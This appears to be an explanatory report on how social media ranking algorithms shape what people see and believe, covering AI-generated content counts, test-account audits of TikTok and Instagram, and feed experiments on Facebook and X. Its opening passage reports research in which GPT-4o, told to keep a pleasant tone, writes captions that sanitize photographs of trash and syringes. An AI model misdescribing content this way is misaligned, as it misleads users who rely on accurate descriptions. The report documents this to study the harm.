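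Herlihy and colleagues produced such a caption with GPT-4o. When they removed the instruction about tone, the model accurately described discarded bottles, used syringes and trash. They don't report following a photograph through the last two steps on a live platform, so the experiment shows how the error starts but not how often it reaches anyone.

The caption would pass an output-level test for harmful language. An evaluator has to compare it with the photograph to find the error, and Herlihy and colleagues recommend checking such pairs of inputs and outputs. They also warn that efforts to prevent harm can cause sanitization, since a company may add the instruction about tone to keep its captions pleasant.

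Other harms start with a user's search. When Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to expand the query "outfits for women 50+" without mentioning sensitive attributes, it suggested searches such as "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style". That phrase drops the user's age, so she may get results meant for someone else, even though the phrase itself is inoffensive. When told only that a user was a 25-year-old stock trader, GPT-4o recommended men's clothes.

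### How much AI-generated content people see

Many available counts of AI-generated content cover something narrower than a whole feed. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined top search results in Spain, Germany and Poland and found AI-generated imagery in about 25% of TikTok results and 4.9% of Instagram results. The researchers chose search results because feeds depend heavily on what each user has watched, so their figures don't show how much AI-generated content a typical user sees while scrolling.

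Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) measured misinformation and disinformation on six platforms in four EU countries. AI-generated items made up 24% of the misinformation and disinformation found on TikTok and 19% on YouTube, and most of these items had no label. The shares were 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. The AI-generated items in the sample had about 34 million views, 69% of them on TikTok. These figures exclude harmless AI-generated videos.

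The most widely reported figure is much higher. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, published in June 2026 with data from May, found that 59% of the videos TikTok showed to a new account were AI slop. Kapwing sells video editing and creation tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its staff opened one account, scrolled through the first 500 videos and classified 294 as slop. They counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, along with low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. This definition could include a carefully made AI animation and miss a realistic fake.

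In a separate part of the study, Kapwing took 10,742 videos from the pages for popular hashtags in 20 categories. Some press coverage wrongly linked the 59% to this sample. Slop's share of the sample varied widely by topic, from 1.3% in fashion to 57.4% in videos for children. Search Engine Journal describes a peer-reviewed study in which researchers screened over 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok and could identify only 57 (5.3%) as AI-generated.

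One new account can't represent TikTok's users, and even an accurate 59% wouldn't show what the ranking contributed. If 30% of the videos in the pool were slop, a 59% share of the feed would put *r* at about 3.4. If 59% of the pool were slop, *r* would be 1, and if 80% were, *r* would be about 0.36, so the ranking would be reducing slop's share of the feed. Kapwing had earlier run the same test on YouTube and found that 21% of the first 500 short videos were AI-generated. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reports Kapwing's comment that only Google can say whether the algorithm or the volume of uploads explains the result.

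### From supply to belief

A growing supply of AI-generated content doesn't have to reach many people. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms file a statement of reasons when they restrict content. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counted about 153 million statements in the category "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Most concerned restrictions on visibility, including about 19 million in which a platform ranked the content lower. Only 1.4 million involved labels. The figures show that platforms often limit the exposure of such content, though not necessarily because it is synthetic, and they don't show how much remained visible.

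Platforms can also remove the accounts that post this content or stop them from earning money. YouTube doesn't let people earn money from repetitive content, and *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube removed 16 channels with 35 million subscribers in January 2026. Because this content is cheap to produce, the owners can try again, but they would have to rebuild their audience.

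Audiences may resist too. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar asked 203 adults to rate mock social media posts that varied in style and accuracy. Participants said they were unlikely to engage with any of them, especially clickbait. They said they were less willing to like or comment on false posts, but no less willing to share them. However, people don't always do what they say, and a post can spread widely even if most people ignore it, since 2% of a million viewers sharing it would produce 20,000 shares.

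Exposure may also have little effect on beliefs. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined two large panel surveys of Americans with records of their online activity, one around the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is good evidence against a large effect of using these platforms at that time. The study doesn't cover TikTok, and its data predate today's cheap AI-generated video.

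Garrett's method also can't detect a change that affects users and non-users alike, such as the closure of a local newspaper. Clementson's argument concerns this kind of change, so it is hard to confirm or refute with surveys of individuals. To test it, researchers would have to sample new posts over several years, regardless of how many people saw them, and compare what creators produced under different rankings.

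## Audits from outside with test accounts and public data

Few researchers can see a platform's impression records or change its ranking, but anyone can open an account and record what the platform shows it. A test account, also called a sock puppet, is an account that researchers run for this purpose, often with software. Researchers can also ask real users for copies of their data, or collect the view counts that platforms display publicly.

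### How a test-account audit works

An audit starts with a question that researchers can answer by examining feeds. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, asked whether TikTok treated accounts that had watched Republican videos differently from accounts that had watched Democratic ones.

The researchers then create accounts to suit the question. Each week for 27 weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues opened 21 new accounts with common American names and ages from 22 to 24. Nine accounts watched Democratic videos, nine watched Republican videos, and three skipped this stage as a neutral comparison.

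Scripts keep the accounts alike in every other way. On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported its party. The researchers had matched Democratic and Republican channels by follower and like counts. For the next six days, every account watched up to 1,200 videos on TikTok's main feed, For You, which consists almost entirely of recommendations.

The accounts also have to appear to be in the right place. TikTok infers a user's location from the phone's GPS and network address, so the researchers gave each account its own phone and set both signals to match New York, Texas or Georgia. They reset the phones every week so that traces of an old account wouldn't influence a new one. Without these controls, two feeds might differ only because the phones appeared to be in different states or held traces of earlier accounts.

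Software recorded each recommendation. Of the 567 runs, 323 succeeded and produced 284,093 recommendations. Three language models then read the videos' transcripts and voted on whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked. Only 26% of the recommendations had an English transcript, and the models couldn't consider images or music.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that favoured their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content that favoured the other side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of recommendations to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of recommendations to Republican accounts. Videos praising the opposing party were about equally rare for both groups.

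To test whether popularity explained the skew toward Republican videos, Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models in which recommendations depended only on public metrics such as likes, views and follower counts. The actual skew was much larger than these models predicted. However, TikTok also has engagement data that outsiders can't see, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the supply of videos.

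The first day's videos may also have affected the results. Eight of the 12 Democratic source channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may recommend different videos to someone who watches officials than to someone who watches commentators, regardless of party. The accounts were only a week old, so the results may not apply to people who have used TikTok for years.

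Another risk is that an audit could find no difference between two groups of accounts because the platform never picked up the interests they were meant to have. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, found in a pilot that watching randomly chosen partisan videos had too little effect on TikTok's recommendations. They then had 20 accounts search for well-known partisan channels and watch their videos. Before the main experiment, they checked each account's feed and kept the 17 whose recommendations matched the intended leaning. On 65 politically neutral videos, these accounts saw largely the same comments, but on some videos the order of comments differed more between the political groups than within them.

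### Donated data and public counters

The three methods reveal different things about a recommender system.

| Method | What researchers can observe | What they can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | What the platform shows an account whose behaviour they control | How closely the account resembles real users |
| Data donated by users | What real people saw and did, often over months | What the same people would have seen if they had behaved differently |
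| Public view counters | How many views a post received in total | Who saw the post, and whether the ranking or the audience caused the total |

In the EU, people can request their data from a platform under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and pass it on to researchers. Yan and Wu cite a study of 347 TikTok users who donated data, in which following accounts and liking videos led to more uniform feeds. But donated data can't easily show cause and effect. Someone who follows baking accounts may have just taken up baking, and would have watched more baking videos anyway. People who agree to donate may also differ from those who refuse.

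Test accounts avoid this problem because researchers decide what each account does, but the accounts' behaviour is artificial. Public view counts include all real users, but they don't show what appeared in anyone's feed. EU law gives some researchers a right to request data from large platforms.

### How a feed changes over two weeks

Older audits often used simple rules to simulate a user's interests, such as watching any video with a certain hashtag. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to choose how its 68 test accounts responded to each video. Each account had an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccines, climate change or US politics. The model read the description and transcript of each video. If the video matched the account's interest and opinion, the account watched it to the end, liked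 it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the account usually skipped it after a second or two.

Most accounts searched for and watched 25 videos on their topic before opening the main feed. They then scrolled for up to an hour a day, usually for 15 days. Half of the accounts had also watched 25 cooking videos at the start. Videos matching either interest soon filled about 70% of these accounts' feeds, but nearly all were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the disputed topic after three days made little difference.

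A second group of 32 accounts started with only the disputed topic, although they also watched cooking videos when these appeared. Over the 15 days, the eight climate change accounts received a total of six videos on their topic, the eight vaccine accounts 126, the flat-earth accounts 735 and the politics accounts 5,117.

Pecher and colleagues conclude that TikTok steers users away from topics prone to misinformation. They doubt that popularity alone explains the pattern, since the main hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses. But the script may have contributed, because an account that likes every cooking video gives TikTok an easy alternative to vaccines, and a real person worried about vaccines may not be interested in cooking. Cooking was the only neutral topic, so the audit can't show what would have happened with a less popular one.

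Political test accounts on TikTok that watched only one side's videos mostly received videos from that side, and the balance didn't shift over time. Four other accounts watched both sides equally in January 2026, and TikTok recommended far more left-leaning than right-leaning videos to them. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days. Pecher and colleagues suggest that this may reflect events in the United States at the time.

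This doesn't contradict the Republican skew that Ibrahim and colleagues found. They compared accounts with opposite histories during an election campaign more than a year earlier, whereas these four accounts had mixed histories. Four accounts are also too few to show that TikTok generally favours one side.

### Cloned accounts

Two test accounts that follow the same script can still receive different videos. Each account then reacts to the videos it received, so a small random difference at the start can grow. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* by copying an account's history.

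Researchers recorded the messages in which the TikTok app reported what an account had watched, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them to TikTok. In a test, four accounts cloned this way from one that had watched cooking videos received about as many new cooking videos as the original. Three accounts with no history received considerably fewer.

The researchers used the clones to test what happens when a user loses interest in a topic, starting with cooking. Two clones kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not Interested", an option in the share menu that also appears when users hold a finger on the video. Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for the clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was not significantly different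 from that of an account with no history.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button reduced unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, and in the other five skipping worked about as well. There were probably more cooking videos than they report, because the language model that labelled the videos had missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in an earlier check.

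In the last part, some clones went back to watching the topic they had rejected, while others continued to reject it. For the clones that had been skipping, the topic came back strongly in all five cooking runs, four of the fitness runs and two of the betting runs. It came back strongly less often for the clones that had used the button.

The experiment gives good evidence that these actions caused the feeds to change, because the clones had identical histories and ran at the same time. The return of the topic is harder to interpret, because a clone that starts watching fitness videos again gives TikTok a new signal of interest. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with clones that still rejected fitness videos, so the experiment doesn't show whether the topic returned faster than a new interest would have grown. The return could still matter for a recovering gambler, because a moment's curiosity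 may bring betting videos back.

### Do audit results last?

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier audits and found it surprisingly hard. One audit's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to another's code no longer worked. One of the interests listed in the original instructions was a sports event that had ended years before. The work took about nine person-months over five months, during which the structure of TikTok's website changed several times. TikTok banned five of the test accounts near the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

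In an earlier audit, Boeker and Urman found that following a creator affected recommendations more than anything else a user did. When Mosnar and colleagues ran their version in early 2025, more than three and a half years after the original, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. The average similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had also fallen, from 35% to 10%.

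But the new result about following may be wrong. After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for the data it held on their test accounts. The viewing histories matched what the accounts had done almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used on TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. So following may have seemed weak only because TikTok hadn't registered it. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so TikTok may not have registered some of their accounts' likes, although it probably still registered which videos they watched.

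The choice of measure can also change an audit's result. Mosnar and colleagues tested whether location affects TikTok's recommendations by comparing the hashtags of videos in different accounts' feeds. Their strict measure divides the number of hashtags two videos share by the total number of different hashtags across the two, so videos that share two of ten hashtags are 20% similar. By this measure, accounts in the United States were 25% to 38% similar to each other, and similarities involving accounts in other countries were mostly about a tenth of that. A looser measure counts two videos as similar if they share any hashtag. By that measure, the figures were 80% to 90% within the United States and mostly around 65% for the other comparisons. A researcher could use the same feeds to report that location changes almost everything on TikTok or that it changes rather little, depending on the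 measure.

Suppose an audit finds that TikTok recommends too many dangerous diet videos, and the company changes its ranking. A regulator can't tell whether the change worked unless someone can repeat the audit. Even if a repeat finds fewer such videos, the reason may be that creators stopped making them. Mosnar and colleagues therefore recommend audits that run continuously on several platforms, but platforms would have to tolerate the test accounts. TikTok's stronger bot detection prevented Ibrahim and colleagues from collecting data after 11 November 2024, so they couldn't check whether the skew outlasted the election.

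### What would people have watched anyway?

A scripted account can show what a platform recommends, but real people also search, subscribe and choose among recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Watts and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, proposed a way to separate the recommender's effect from the user's choices. One bot copies what a real user watched, while a counterfactual bot follows a fixed rule for choosing among YouTube's recommendations. The difference between what the two bots watch estimates what the user's own choices added.

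Suppose a user with a taste for partisan videos watches 100 more videos, and 40 of them are highly partisan. A bot with the same watch history also watches 100 more, but only ones that YouTube recommends. If 25 of the bot's videos are highly partisan, the recommendations are more moderate than the user's choices, and if 55 are, the recommendations are more partisan.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that a bot that relied entirely on recommendations watched, on average, less partisan content than the real user it was compared with. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan content. They conclude that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch has mostly reflected their own preferences, and that recommendations have had a moderating effect, if any.

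In a *Nature* review summarized by Reissman (2024), Watts and others make the same argument about social media more generally, that false and extreme content mostly reaches a small minority who look for it. For example, Facebook reported in 2017 that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans, but those posts made up only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

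The bot's result may not capture the whole effect of YouTube's recommendations because, as with a chronological baseline, past recommendations can hide part of it. If YouTube introduced someone to a partisan channel in 2017 and they subscribed, their later visits count as their own choice.

Recommendations and users' choices also interact. If three of every 20 recommended videos are extreme, a bot that chooses at random will watch extreme videos 15% of the time. A person who always picks the extreme ones could watch nothing else, yet might never have found them without the recommendations. Even if recommendations have a moderating effect on average, they could still lead some people to more extreme videos.

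Ibrahim and colleagues argue that results from YouTube and Facebook may not carry over to TikTok, where users have much less control over their feeds. This is plausible, since a person who opens TikTok usually starts watching before choosing anything. But the test accounts in their audit didn't make choices as real people do, so the audit couldn't measure how much of a real user's viewing results from the user's own choices.

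### Half a million observations from 67 accounts

Many users believe that TikTok shows political posts to fewer people because of the side they take. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested this in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*. In April 2026, they recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. The accounts took opposing sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. To compare accounts of different sizes, the researchers divided each video's views by its author's follower count.

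They first treated every hourly reading of a relevant video as a separate observation. The difference between the sides had a p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and the p-value for Trump was even smaller. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is really none, so these results looked like overwhelming evidence.

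The researchers then calculated one figure per account, and the difference disappeared. The p-values were 0.81 for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and 0.71 for Trump. Immigration enforcement had too few videos for a useful test.

The two analyses disagree because hourly readings of the same video are nearly identical. A video with 10,000 views at noon will probably have about 10,000 at one o'clock. The reliability of a comparison between political sides therefore depends on the number of accounts. Similarly, measuring one boy and one girl a thousand times each would give their heights very accurately but reveal almost nothing about whether boys are generally taller than girls.

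Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the actual ones:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of observations, *m* is the number per account and *ρ* is the correlation between observations from the same account. If *ρ* is 0, every observation adds new information and the effective sample size is *n*. It falls to the number of accounts as *ρ* rises to 1.

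The 67 accounts have about 8,313 observations each. With an illustrative *ρ* of 0.5, the formula gives 556,946 / 4,157, or about 134. Collecting the data every half hour would double both *n* and *m* but leave the result at about 134, so the researchers would need more accounts to learn much more.

Ibrahim and Girmay instead measured the correlation within each video and found it was 0.98. The 173,050 readings of videos on the three topics therefore carried about as much information as 960 independent ones. Even that figure overstates the evidence about politics, since those videos came from only 59 accounts.

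The researchers confirmed the problem by randomly shuffling the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, which removed any real connection between politics and views. A sound test should still give a significant result about 5% of the time. The test that compared accounts did so 4% of the time, and the test that compared hourly readings did so 95% of the time.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israeli one, and most pro-Palestinian posts were in Arabic. The difference in followers affects the comparison because views don't rise in proportion to followers. In the Trump group, an account with ten times as many followers would typically get only about five times as many views, so it would look about half as visible per follower.

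The study doesn't show that TikTok treats both sides equally. Its results are compatible with pro-Trump accounts having more views per follower in up to about three quarters of pairings with accounts from the other side, so they exclude only fairly large differences. Posts critical of Trump and posts supporting Palestinians also got more likes, shares and saves per view than posts from the other side. Ibrahim and Girmay suggest that users may mistake an unusually engaged audience for a suppressed one. But if TikTok rewards engagement, those posts might have been expected to get more views, and public counts can't show whether a hidden penalty cancelled that advantage.

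Recommendations to the same test account influence each other. In their study of the 2024 election, Ibrahim and colleagues allowed for this by grouping the recommendations by account and week in their regressions.

### One new account on Instagram

In November 2026 the Nexus Project, a group that studies antisemitism, published a much smaller test in *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram*. A researcher opened a new account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The first was an AI-generated video that seemed to show Jews worshipping the Antichrist. Instagram recommended 15 videos in less than an hour, and the Nexus Project counted 14 of them as antisemitic, according to The Christian Century's *Instagram is rife with antisemitic content, report says*.

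The Nexus Project blames Meta's decision in January 2025 to loosen its moderation of hate speech. Meta said that the guide contains factual inaccuracies and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms has been consistent since 2025 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*).

Harrison Dupré then ran her own test, described in a second article, *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026). She searched for words such as "rabbi" and "Judaism" and opened some of the hateful posts among the results, without liking anything or following anyone. Within an hour, conspiracy theories about Jews had taken over the feed. Meta replied that opening an account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case".

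Meta has a point about how common such feeds are, because both accounts looked at hateful posts on purpose and neither test shows how many real users do the same. It is also uncertain how often accounts that behave this way end up with such a feed, since only two were tested. If only 22% did, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of both test accounts getting one. The 14 videos add little evidence about this rate, because they all came from one account and each may have led to the next.

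Even a single account can show that a failure is possible. Instagram's safeguards didn't stop a new account from receiving almost nothing but antisemitic videos, and the second test suggests that this wasn't a one-off. A curious teenager could behave much as these accounts did.

Meta's prevalence figure doesn't refute that, because an average doesn't show how unevenly users see hateful posts. The figure also counts only violations of Meta's rules. When the Nexus Project reported videos, Instagram replied that they didn't break the rules, so the figure might not have included them.

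The tests can't show that the 2025 policy caused the problem, because nobody ran them before the change. They also don't separate the effect of searching from that of watching. To do that, researchers could open 100 accounts, have all of them search for "synagogue", and have half watch the antisemitic videos while the other half skip them. They could run the same test with "church" and "mosque" for comparison. This would show how readily Instagram fills a new account's feed with hateful videos, but only Meta's records could show how many real users have such a feed.

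## Experiments that switch a platform's algorithm on or off

An audit that uses test accounts can record what a feed shows, but not whether the feed changes anyone's mind, because a test account has no political opinions. Surveying the users of different feeds doesn't settle the question either, because people who turn off a platform's ranking may be older or follow the news more closely than people who leave it on. The two groups might disagree about politics whichever feed they used.

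Random assignment removes this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody has measured. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment must have caused the difference.

Some participants ignore their assignment, so researchers usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone in their original group:

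intention-to-treat effect = average outcome of everyone assigned to feed A − average outcome of everyone assigned to feed B

Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a ranked feed and 1,000 to a chronological one, and 100 people in each group use the other feed instead. On a 100-point scale of support for some policy, the first group averages 54 and the second 50, so the intention-to-treat effect is 4 points. Leaving out the 200 people who switched could bias the result, because they may differ from those who stayed. If some left the ranked feed because its politics annoyed them, excluding them would make the feed look more persuasive than it was.

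The intention-to-treat effect is usually smaller than the effect of using the feed. In the example, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second used the ranked feed, a difference of 80 percentage points. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect of 4 points by 0.8 gives an effect of about 5 points on people who keep to their assignment. This calculation assumes that the assignment influenced opinions only through the feed people used.

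### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US presidential election, while the rest kept the platforms' usual ranking. The experiment was part of a collaboration between academics and Meta and had around 40,000 volunteers, according to ABS-CBN News' *Facebook's algorithm doesn't alter people's beliefs*.

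Participants were heavy users, and the chronological feed reduced their time on the platforms by about a fifth. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79).

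It also changed what they saw. The last column of the table applies the reported changes to the average shares.

| Content | Share of ranked feed | Change under chronological feed | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
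| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |

Facebook users with the chronological feed also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, political knowledge, disagreement over issues or other key attitudes. Two companion experiments on Facebook, one that removed reshared posts and one that reduced posts from like-minded sources, didn't detectably change political attitudes either.

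A small sample can't explain these results. If 20,000 people took part on each platform, split evenly between two groups, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000), or about 0.014 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval would then be the estimate ± roughly 0.03 standard deviations, narrow enough to detect even a small effect of 0.1.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the collaboration, said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, or the platforms may already have been around too long. People also get information elsewhere. In an interview, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), Andrew Guess added that the chronological feed had changed many things at once, which made the net effect hard to predict. For example, if dubious news and insults both make people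 more hostile, a feed with more dubious news and fewer insults might leave them about as hostile as before.

The experiment is evidence about the ranking that Meta used in late 2020, and that ranking changed before the experiment ended. Facebook's feed has changed a great deal since then. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) notes that an update in 2021 explicitly reduced the visibility of political and civic news.

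### Emergency changes during the experiment

After the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, some of them meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The public knows little about most of them. Tech Policy Press's *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* reports that a leaked congressional memo describes only 12. Some of these reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that it was hate speech or a call to violence, so a post scored at 60% confidence lost 60% of its distribution.

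In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that these measures changed the ranked feed Guess and colleagues used for comparison, and that the study didn't report them. Using separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between early November 2020 and early March 2021. That period includes about the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects users from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

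If the measures had lowered the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, its usual share would have been roughly 2.6% / 0.76 = 3.4%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would then have been about 28% higher than the ranked feed's share, rather than 69% higher. The real correction is probably smaller, because the measures covered only part of the experiment. It is also uncertain, because the studies define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

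Guess and colleagues had accepted in their paper that replacing the usual feed with a different alternative might have changed the results, but Bagchi and colleagues are concerned about the usual feed itself. The wider dispute is about Meta's role. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two of the project's researchers, argues that studies are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories. In the project's defence, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics says that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor findings.

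The criticism weakens the conclusion about misinformation more than the one about attitudes. If Facebook's ranked feed had contained more untrustworthy content, the amount would have been closer to that in the chronological feed, so there would have been less reason to expect attitudes to differ. But the measures against hate speech may have made the ranked feed more civil than usual. Without those measures, the chronological feed might have reduced incivility by more than 43%, and nobody knows whether that would have affected attitudes.

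### X in 2023

The Facebook experiment only switched the ranking off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching the ranking both on and off, without the platform's help. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, regardless of which one they had used before. Participants earned the equivalent of $2.50 for using the assigned feed and returning for a second survey about seven weeks later.

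Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed and 1,206 on the chronological one. Within each group, the experiment compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the same one, so it estimated the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off. The table gives the intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations, with p-values in brackets. For attitudes, positive numbers mean a shift towards conservative or pro-Kremlin positions.

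| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.140 (0.014) | −0.055 (0.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 (0.016) | +0.035 (0.150) |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.083 (0.026) | 0.000 (0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.123 (0.007) | +0.007 (0.773) |
| All questions on policies and current news | +0.124 (0.004) | +0.017 (0.453) |
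| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 (0.824) | +0.002 (0.883) |

Switching the algorithm on changed opinions on all three political topics. In the raw data, 25.2% of the people who switched it on thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

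Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or party identification, which fits the Facebook result. This suggests that seven weeks on X's ranked feed changed people's views on particular issues, but not which party they identified with or how they felt about the other one.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that let the researchers check, 89% were on their assigned feed. Estimates that allow for people using the other feed were very similar.

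The effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. The effects were also measured at a particular time, more than six months after Elon Musk bought the platform and a year before he endorsed Trump. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggests that the shift was a by-product of ranking for engagement. In a country where other political content is more engaging, the same kind of ranking could push opinions in another direction.

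### From the feed to the follow network

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effects of the algorithm last because it influences whom people follow. Their evidence covers several steps:

1. The ranked feed shows people more posts from political activists. The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both of a participant's feeds. Activists' posts appeared 27% more often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often. Conservative posts appeared 20% more often and liberal ones 3% more often.
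2. Some people follow the accounts they discover. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed and shared their X usernames, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Switching it on had no significant effect on following liberal accounts or news outlets.
3. The new follows change the chronological feed. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was 9 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 15% of posts to about 24%.
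4. People keep these accounts when they leave the ranked feed. Those who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

The third step is direct evidence that a ranking can change the baseline researchers measure it against, as Lum and Lazovich's simulation predicted. The two groups' chronological feeds did not differ in this way before the experiment, so the difference probably arose during it. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if 24% of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the whole sample, the estimate is based on about 140 people.

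*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) also provides evidence that the accounts people follow affect their politics. The experiment encouraged young American adults to follow five progressive-minded video creators between August and December 2024, which increased their political engagement. It didn't change how anyone's feed was ranked, so it doesn't show that an algorithm's effects last.

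New follows probably can't account for most of the change in opinion on X. Only 3.7 percentage points more people followed any conservative account, so for these extra followers alone to raise the group's average by 0.124 standard deviations, each would have had to move by more than three standard deviations (0.124 / 0.037), which is implausible. People who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, but there were few such people. Most of the shift therefore probably came from posts that people saw in the ranked feed without following anyone new. New follows better explain why a chronological feed might not reverse the shift. Another possible reason is that people who have changed their minds about Zelensky don't change them back just because they see fewer posts about him.

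### Is the difference between on and off real?

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't prove that the effects differ. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a statistics blog post, gives the example of two experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The first looks like strong evidence and the second like none, but their estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, a difference of 1.53. If the experiments are identical in design, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each estimate. The estimates are then only about 1.1 of these standard errors apart, which could easily be due to chance.

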